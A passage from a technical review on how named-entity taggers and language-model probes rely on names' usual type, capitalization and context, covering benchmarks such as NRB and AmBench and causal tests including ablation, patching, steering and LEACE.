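The first three are feature-based taggers, in which a separate network learns to label names from a language model's activations. In the last two, training also adjusts the language model. The scores on news text are within about one point of each other, but those on NRB range from 28 to 76. Using context evidently does little to raise a tagger's score on ordinary test text.

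All the taggers found the boundaries of more than 99% of the names in NRB, so nearly all their errors were in the type they assigned. But the team had chosen single capitalized words to make the boundaries easy to find, and a detector of capital letters could find these names too. NRB therefore tests entity type, and a model's success at finding the names is not good evidence that it represents entity status.

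The NRB scores also overstate how often the taggers would fail in ordinary text, because the benchmark includes only sentences that Stanford's tagger got wrong. Another tagger could score better partly because it makes different mistakes from Stanford's.

BERT-LSTM learned from BERT's activations, much as a probe does, and scored only 38 on NRB, lower than fine-tuned BERT. When Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with most of its weights set to random values, its NRB score fell to about the level of the feature-based taggers. What BERT learned before fine-tuning was evidently important for using context, even though BERT-LSTM made little use of it. A probe that follows a name's usual type may also miss contextual information that the model has.

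Three changes to the training also helped: masking some names, keeping the lower half of BERT fixed, and adding misleading signals to some names' input activations. With all three, BERT-large scored 89.7 on NRB, while its score on news text stayed at 92.8. Masking alone raised the NRB score from 75.6 to 82.9.

The same pattern appeared in machine translations of both sets into seven other languages. Fine-tuned BERT models scored between 54 and 72 on NRB and between 86 and 96 on WTS.

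#### Learning from very few examples

*Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the two sets to study why BERT labels names better when worked examples accompany each input. With five training examples of each type, adding the worked examples raised F1 on WTS from 27 to 68, but on NRB only from 16 to 29. With 20 per type, the worked examples still helped on WTS but slightly reduced the score on NRB.

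In an NRB sentence that begins "A post office operated at Clinton", BERT with the worked examples gave "Clinton" a probability of 0.38 of being a person and 0.33 of being a location. The examples often led BERT to label words as people when it had previously treated them as outside any name. This change was correct 95% of the time on WTS but only 29% of the time on NRB. Most of the improvement evidently came from BERT relying on the names' usual types, though the WTS results alone could easily have suggested a better understanding of the sentences.

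### Why swapping names can create wrong labels

Earlier studies tried to separate names from context by replacing the names. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, replaced mentions in the ACE 2005 collection with random strings of words, in both the training and test text. In one version, "Putin" always became "the united". In the other, each mention received its own string, so a second "Putin" might become "which girl". They used an uncased BERT tagger, so the results don't depend on capitals:

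| Text | F1, all types | F1, persons | F1, organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| One random string for each name | 62.3 | 73.4 | 44.3 |
| A new random string for each mention | 51.6 | 61.8 | 39.4 |

The drops show that names carry much of the information that taggers use. They don't show how often a tagger ignored context that gave the answer, because many contexts fit several types. If a program replaces "James" with "Liverpool" in Ghaddar and colleagues' example "James won the league" and keeps the label "person", a tagger that answers "organization" counts as wrong, although readers would agree with it. Lin and colleagues' "the united won the league" would have the same problem. They acknowledge that their replacements can make it impossible to determine a type from the sentence, but argue that this is also common in real text.

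Ghaddar and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling the names in the CoNLL text across types. The F1 of fine-tuned BERT-large fell from 92.9 to 25.5, far below its 75.6 on NRB, where a person had checked that the context indicated the type. Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference, although the two tests also use different kinds of text.

#### How often context settles the type

In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) took 200 words from the CoNLL text that a context-only tagger had labeled wrongly, hid each word and asked annotators to choose its type from the rest of the sentence. The majority answer was right for 23.5% of the words and wrong for 55.5%, and the other 21% had no majority answer. These were unusually difficult cases, but they show that a tagger isn't always at fault when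 it fails to find the type from context.

They also found that, on the CoNLL text, BERT scored 92.5 with both the word and its context, 80.3 with only the word and 51.6 with only the context. They removed the word by replacing it with a token that BERT had not learned to use, which may have lowered the last score.

Replacing a name with another of the same type avoids most wrong labels. For example, "James won the league" could become "Hiroshi won the league" with no change of label. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal and Wallace, 2020) replaced names with plausible ones of the same type but a different national origin, and found that taggers recognized names from some origins much more reliably than names from others. Such replacements are a good test of whether a detector works for many kinds of names, but they can't separate a name's usual type from its type in context, because the two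 still agree.

Random replacement may still be useful for training. Lin and colleagues found that the tagger handled unseen mentions better when every training mention had its own random string than when repeated mentions of a name shared one. Recall on unseen mentions was 54% rather than 47%, and precision was 49% rather than 38%. The tagger apparently learned more from context when memorizing names couldn't help.

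### Ambiguous names in newer language models

The largest recent test of ambiguous names is AmBench, by Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*. It contains about 12,000 real but mostly uncommon names that are one letter away from the name of something else. "Adomite", for instance, is a real surname that resembles the mineral adamite. The team put each name into five short texts, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and asked 12 language models to find personal information. The table gives the share of names that five of the models recognized as people:

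| Model | Popular first names | All ambiguous names | Names like locations | Names like minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.996 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.993 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.981 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Newer models do much better. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognized 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names without falsely marking anything else as a person. They conclude that the latest models may have closed the gap and that the benchmark needs to be harder.

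Unlike NRB, AmBench deliberately uses texts that would suit either a person or something else, and two annotators checked that they did. A model that takes "Adomite" for a mineral may therefore have made a reasonable guess from an unfamiliar word and an ambiguous text, rather than ignored the context. In a survey that focused on names the models often got wrong, people recognized only 66% of the ambiguous names and 33% of those that resembled minerals.

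The models' answers also depended on the prompt. Adding an instruction to consider unusual names and an example much like the test items raised GPT-5-mini's score on mineral-like names from 0.58 to 0.93. The low scores without this help therefore don't mean that the model couldn't process the names as people. AmBench is best read as a test of how spelling influences a model when the context doesn't determine a name's type.

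#### Names that are also places

Names that exactly match a place were a bigger problem in another of the team's experiments. They gave simulated conversations to parts of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarize how people use its Claude models without revealing private information. Popular first names appeared in 7.6% of the summaries, despite instructions to leave names out. Most of these were also place names, such as Austin and Virginia. The ambiguous names from AmBench appeared less often, in 3.9% of summaries on average.

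When the simulated user also asked Claude to keep the name intact, the figure for ambiguous names rose to 18.2%, while the figure for popular names didn't change. This increase probably reflects confusion about whose instructions to follow as well as about the names, so it doesn't measure either kind of confusion separately.

### Testing whether a detector follows usual type or context

Many of NRB's sentences, such as the one about Obama in Fukui Prefecture, identify the type only after the name. To test a left-to-right model, the tester has to put the identifying context first, as in "the prefecture's smallest coastal city is Obama".

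Agarwal and colleagues give several contexts that allow only one type, including "My name is" for a person and "The flight to" for a location. A tester can cross them with names that have different usual types. The values below are invented and show the average activation of a supposed person detector at the name:

| Name | After "My name is" | After "The flight to" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinton", usually a person | 10 | 6 |
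| "Madrid", usually a place | 5 | 1 |

This detector's activation changes by 4 when the context changes and by 5 when the name changes, so the name's usual type matters slightly more than the context. The detector responds more strongly to Clinton the town than to a person called Madrid, so its AUROC is 0 on the two cells where usual type and context conflict. Its AUROC is 0.75 over all four cells and could be close to 1 in ordinary text, where such conflicts are rare.

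Some contexts should end in an ordinary word, as in "my name is unusual", to catch a detector that fires on anything after "my name is".

The tester also has to measure a name's usual type rather than assume it. In the CoNLL text, city names such as "Philadelphia" often refer to sports teams and therefore count as organizations. Agarwal and colleagues found that about a third of the organizations in the test text occur in sports scores. A probe trained on CoNLL could learn that "Philadelphia" is usually an organization, even if the name mostly referred to the city in the language model's training text. For a probe, the tester should therefore check the usual type in the probe's training text and, where possible, in the model's.

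#### Following the response across layers

A model might start with a word's usual type and revise it as later layers take in more context. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) gives examples from uncased BERT. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes first labeled "toronto" as a place, then as an organization after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", or soundly beaten. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", they first treated "today" as a common noun and a date, then "china today" as the name of a television network.

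In the second example, entity status changes as well as type, and capitalization can't explain this because the model is uncased. But these are selected examples from one early model, and each probe could use its own layer and all earlier ones. The second example would also be harder for a left-to-right model, because "blacked out" comes after the name.

For a current model, the tester can train a probe on each layer and calculate the effects of name and context there. If the model's initial classification relies on the name and later layers revise it using context, the effect of the name should shrink in later layers while the effect of context grows. A single neuron or latent belongs to one layer, so the tester can only measure whether it follows the name or the context at that layer.

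A model's representations of two entities with the same name can separate even when both entities are the same type. The two Georgias that Sakata and colleagues studied, for example, are both places. "Oxford" would be a better word for testing type, because it can be a city or a university. Their clustering score combines ambiguity within a type and ambiguity between types, so it doesn't show how well the models represent type in context.

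Another of their experiments suggests a test that doesn't require a trained probe. They took the activations from an entity's name and inserted them into a question that asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities the name referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly up to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester could insert the activations from "Clinton" or "Oxford" and ask about the type instead. A correct answer would be evidence that the activations encode the name's type in context, but a wrong one could mean only that the model can't use them in their new position.

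## What the results imply for claims that models represent entity types

A researcher who reports that a language model represents entity types may mean any of three things. Each needs different evidence, and a different result would refute it:

| Claim | Controls that bear on it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode entity type from the model's activations | New words in the test data, balanced letter case, surface baselines | The probe does no better than the surface baselines |
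| A particular unit responds to entity type and not to its surface correlates | All five controls, plus names with more than one type | The unit fires on capitalized common words, misses lowercase or invented names, or follows a name's usual type against the context |
| The model uses that unit as a signal of entity type | Causal tests, which change the unit and measure the effect on the output | Changing the unit affects the output no more than changing a random one |

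Each claim includes the one above it, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the next. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of athletes in particular sports, so a probe could use them to identify such athletes. They then averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada. These neurons support the first claim but not the second.

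The first claim can also hold without the third. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT's final layer to predict where phrases begin and end. The probes were right 85% of the time for beginnings and 83% for ends, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing this information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words, so BERT apparently wasn't using it at that layer.

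*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector to the activations can change it. Neither claim requires a single unit that tracks the concept.

Negative results also differ in how much they rule out. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe did not find entity type at that layer. A unit that fails a control should not be labeled as representing entity type, but the model may still represent entity type across several units. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A large model could similarly have separate units for politicians, athletes and musicians, none of which would pass a test for persons in general.

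### From patterns of results to a label

The table shows how different detectors that someone might label "person detectors" would respond. In the columns with two phrases, "yes" means the detector's value is clearly higher for the first phrase. Wilson Brown is an invented basketball player.

| Detector | "a speech by obama" | "Tables were moved" | "OBAMA" over "TABLES" | "Wilson Brown" | "her sister hope" over "her last hope" | "Paris", the city |
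|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Name shape | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Familiarity | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mentions | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Persons | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mixture | weaker | some | smaller gap | varies | smaller gap | varies |

The first five columns of the table are the five controls. They can't separate a detector of mentions from a detector of persons, so the table needs the last column. Several other distinctions depend on a single column. Only the invented name separates name shape from familiarity, and only the two uses of "hope" separate name shape from mentions. Those columns need the most examples and the most careful matching.

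Many real detectors will probably fall in the last row. Suppose a supposed person detector has these average values, which are invented:

| Phrase | Title case | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| A speech by Obama | 10 | 6 |
| A speech by Wilson Brown | 9 | 5 |
| Her sister Hope | 8 | 4 |
| Her last hope | 4 | 0 |
| A flight to Paris | 8 | 4 |

Title case adds 4 to the score in every row, so the detector responds to capitals. But it also scores "hope" 4 higher when the word names the sister, in either letter case. Capitals and name-likeness can't explain that difference, because the word and its letter case are the same in both uses. Familiarity matters little, since the invented player scores only 1 less than Obama.

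The label "person detector" is still wrong. Paris scores 8, only 2 less than Obama, and even that difference could come from the words before the name. A better label would be "mentions and capitals, perhaps with a slight preference for people".

The label matters in practice because "Her Last Hope" and "her sister hope" both score 4, so no threshold can mark the lowercase name without also marking the capitalized common noun. With a threshold of 5, the detector would find nearly every name in a newspaper but miss the sister's lowercase name in a chat message.

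### If capitals are evidence of a name

One could object that a true entity signal should weaken when a name is lowercased, because capitalization is good evidence that a word is a name. The lowercase control would then seem to count correct behavior against a unit.

The objection depends on distinguishing a signal's cue from its content. The cue is what the model computes the signal from, and the content is what the signal stands for in the rest of the model's processing. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, but people treat its sound as a sign of fire. Similarly, a unit's cue could be capitals and its content "this is a name". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related view, that a latent gets its meaning from the whole causal chain between the prompt and the output.

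The objection is right that a weaker response to "paris" doesn't by itself refute an entity label. But an entity signal computed partly from capitals still differs from a plain capital detector in three ways:

- **Capitalized words that aren't names.** A capital detector gives "Her Last Hope" the same value as "Her Sister Hope". An entity signal should be lower for the first, because the context outweighs the capital.
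- **Names that only the context identifies.** An entity signal should be higher for "her sister hope" than for "her last hope", even if both values are low.
- **Effects on the output.** Raising an entity signal at "hope" should make the model more likely to continue with "who" than with "which". Raising a signal of letter case should instead make the model more likely to write "Hope" when it repeats the word.

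The hardest case is a unit that fails the first two tests but passes the third. It responds only to capitalization, yet the model uses it as a sign of a name. "Entity signal" would be a fair description of its role in the model, but anyone who used it to find names would pick out capitalized words whether or not they were names.

There is some evidence that, when producing text, models distinguish capitals that open a sentence from at least some capitals that mark a name. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence, and calculated from the model's weights how these neurons affect the next word. The neurons raise the probability of most capitalized tokens, especially words such as "However" and "Finally", but the capitalized tokens whose probability they lower most include proper nouns. This evidence is about predicting the next word rather than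 recognizing a name already in the text.

### Causal tests

Testing the third claim requires changing a unit inside the model. All four tests below can use the phrases "her sister hope" and "her last hope", each followed by a comma. The tester measures how much more probable "who" is than "which" as the next word.

#### Ablating the unit

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a neuron, the tester sets its value at "hope" to zero, or to its average on common nouns, and runs the rest of the model. If the model uses the unit as a signal that a word names a person, the preference for "who" after "her sister hope" should shrink.

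A latent needs an extra step, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe the procedure:

1. Convert the activations into latents and back again, changing nothing, and run the rest of the model. This is the baseline.
2. Do the same with one latent set to zero.
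3. Compare the two outputs.

Comparing the second run with the unmodified model would mix the latent's effect with the autoencoder's errors.

Ablation experiments also need random controls, because any damage can make a model worse. Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents that were active during a task that required Gemma 2 2B to match words to labels given in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average, so the large drop was specific to the chosen latents.

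Finding no change is much weaker evidence, because other parts of a model can often compensate. Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of a multilingual BERT to zero without affecting its output. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing one neuron for French increased prediction loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the test phrases, the model can also attend to "sister" when predicting "who" or "which", so it may not need the unit at "hope".

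#### Patching between matched sentences

Patching replaces the unit's value with one from another sentence. The tester records the value at "hope" in "her sister hope", inserts it at the same word in "her last hope", and checks whether "who" becomes more likely. The opposite patch should make "which" more likely after "her sister hope". "Hope" is written identically in both phrases, so the patch can't be transferring a difference in capitalization or spelling.

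A good patch also leaves other properties unchanged. Hoang and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark, which tests this with prompts about cities. Transferring the right part of the activations from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should change the model's answer about the country from France to Japan, but not its answer about the language. For entity type, a tester could patch between "my name is Clinton" and "the flight to Clinton", then check that the model still repeats the name correctly.

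A single unit may carry too little of the signal to change the output by itself. Antverg and Belinkov got clear effects by shifting groups of neurons toward their average values for a different label. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 changed 37% of the Spanish words they tested into the same word with a different grammatical gender, while setting the 50 neurons to zero never did this. But 49% of the words changed in total, so about a quarter of the changes were side effects. A successful patch can likewise transfer something that only correlates with entity type, such as familiarity.

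#### Steering

Steering adds a unit's direction to the activations, often at a much greater strength than the model itself produces. If a person unit works as labeled, adding its direction at "hope" in "her last hope" should make the model treat the word as referring to a person. Steering shows how a unit can affect the output. For example, steering with the familiarity latents changed how often models refused to answer.

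Steering a unit doesn't show what normally activates it. If a researcher strengthened one of the punctuation neurons described above, the model would be more likely to produce capitalized words. The researcher might call it a neuron for capitals, although it normally fires on punctuation.

The opposite inference is equally unsafe. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) examined the latents most active in Gemma 2 9B when the prompt asked for a response in capitals, and reports that steering with them did not make the model write in capitals.

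A unit's effects can also vary with context. Hoang and colleagues tested latents that an automatic search had chosen for controlling which country the model assigned to a city. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, from three autoencoders, only 25 changed the model's output in a consistent direction when removed. A person unit might have different effects after different names, so the tester should try many names.

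#### Removing the letter-case direction

The fourth test removes letter case from the activations and retrains the entity-type probe. If the probe still does well, it doesn't depend on any letter-case information that a linear probe could use.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for this, also called LEACE. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average activations. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups, it removes a single direction. If the activations encode letter case perfectly, the formula reduces to

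*x*′ = *x* − (*c* − *c̄*)(*μ*<sub>C</sub> − *μ*<sub>L</sub>)

where *x* is a token's activations, *c* is 1 for a capitalized token and 0 for a lowercase one, *c̄* is the share of tokens with capitals, and *μ*<sub>C</sub> and *μ*<sub>L</sub> are the average activations for the two groups.

The effect of LEACE depends heavily on the text used to calculate the averages. Suppose the model has a direction, separate from letter case, with a value of 1 for entity tokens and 0 for all others. In the earlier 1,000-token example, the average value along this direction is 0.655 for capitalized tokens and 0.006 for lowercase ones. LEACE would remove this difference of about 0.65 along with letter case, shrinking the gap between a capitalized name and a lowercase common word from 1 to 0.35.

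In a real model, where activations are noisy, the probe's score could then fall even though the model represents entity status separately. If half of the names and half of the other words are capitalized, the two averages are equal and LEACE does not change the entity direction. The tester should therefore calculate the letter-case direction from a balanced contrast set.

Methods that find the direction by training a probe have the same problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe also gave weight to other features, even in a setup designed to favor learning only the intended concept.

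LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the property it removes. "Mark" and "mark" are different tokens, and later layers may be able to recover the letter case from other differences between them. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove negation from BERT and measured the distance between the activations of closely matched inputs. In layer 11, the distance shrank by only about 10%, though removing a random direction had almost no effect.

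#### Removing entity type instead

Elazar and colleagues did the reverse and removed named-entity labels from an uncased BERT, which never receives capitals. They trained a linear probe to predict the labels, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. This took 133 directions. They then tested how well BERT could predict words:

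| | Word visible to BERT | Word hidden from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 94.0% | 57.7% |
| Named-entity labels removed | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 92.6% | 56.9% |

Removing the labels did much more harm than removing random directions. Giving BERT the correct labels again and retraining its output layer restored its accuracy on visible words, which suggests that losing the labels caused most of the damage. This is the most direct evidence that a model uses information about entities without relying on capitals. However, the experiment removed many directions rather than a single unit, and some of the effect may come from related information, such as which words are proper nouns.

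The removal method has since turned out to be imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. To remove detailed part-of-speech tags, the old method took out 765 directions, almost as many as BERT has dimensions. This lowered accuracy on visible words from 94% to 15%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 5%. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 71%, and the random control stayed at 94%.

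The named-entity experiment was not repeated because the data weren't available. The closest comparison is broad part-of-speech categories, for which the old method removed 240 directions. The old method lowered accuracy by 21 points and LEACE lowered it by only 4, but both did more harm than their random controls. The named-entity effect is therefore probably real but may be considerably smaller than 11 points.

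### Latents that seemed to detect reasoning

Ma and colleagues' January 2026 work on supposed reasoning latents shows how a label can fail when researchers test it this thoroughly. They required a reasoning latent to respond to reasoning, to keep responding when the reasoning was reworded, and to not respond to other text containing the same phrases. They began with the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

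Many of these latents failed the token-insertion test described earlier. For 248 of those that passed, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples. Gemini guessed what pattern each latent responded to and wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most strongly.

A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the latent's value on it was more than half its highest value on the original passages. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the latent's value on it was less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

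None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else, often phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

A small steering experiment didn't support the reasoning label either. Strengthening any one of three top latents in Gemma 3 12B didn't improve its accuracy on either of two hard question sets. On one set, accuracy fell from 38% to 14%, 20% or 33%, depending on the latent. This is weak evidence about what the latents represent, since strong steering can disrupt a model for many reasons.

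#### Why sparse training may favor simple cues

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoder training may favor simple cues. Training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the language model's activations but penalizes it for using many latents. In their simplified model, the activations for reasoning text combine a single direction for a cue such as "wait" with the variation between different ways of expressing the reasoning, which is spread over many directions. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every component and sets the smallest ones to zero.

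Suppose both parts have a strength of 1, the second is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, so its energy, the square of its strength, falls to 64% of the original. A typical component of the second part is only 0.1, so most of these components disappear and about 1% of that part's energy survives. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses nearly everything else about the reasoning. This calculation assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, so it shows why the problem could arise but doesn't estimate how often it does.

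#### What carries over to entities

Capitals accompany names much as "wait" accompanies written-out reasoning, so a search for entity latents will probably turn up latents for capitals too.

The theory may apply less to entities than to reasoning, however. Reasoning can take many forms, but a word either belongs to a name or doesn't, and most annotation schemes have only a few entity types. If a model represents "person" along a single direction, the penalty doesn't favor a latent for capitalization over a latent for "person". The failure of all 248 reasoning latents is therefore weak evidence about how many entity latents would pass.

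The token insertion and paraphrase tests also need changes. Inserting "Paris" would create an entity mention, so the equivalent of token insertion is to add capitals without names. Changing "Obama" to "the former president" would remove the name, but lowercasing it or replacing it with an obscure person's name keeps what the detector should respond to.

Gemini kept searching until it found failures, so its results show that a latent can fail but not how often. Such a search might well find failures even in an entity latent that was right 95% of the time. Contrast sets written in advance can measure the failure rate, and a search like Gemini's can then look for kinds of failure that the sets missed.
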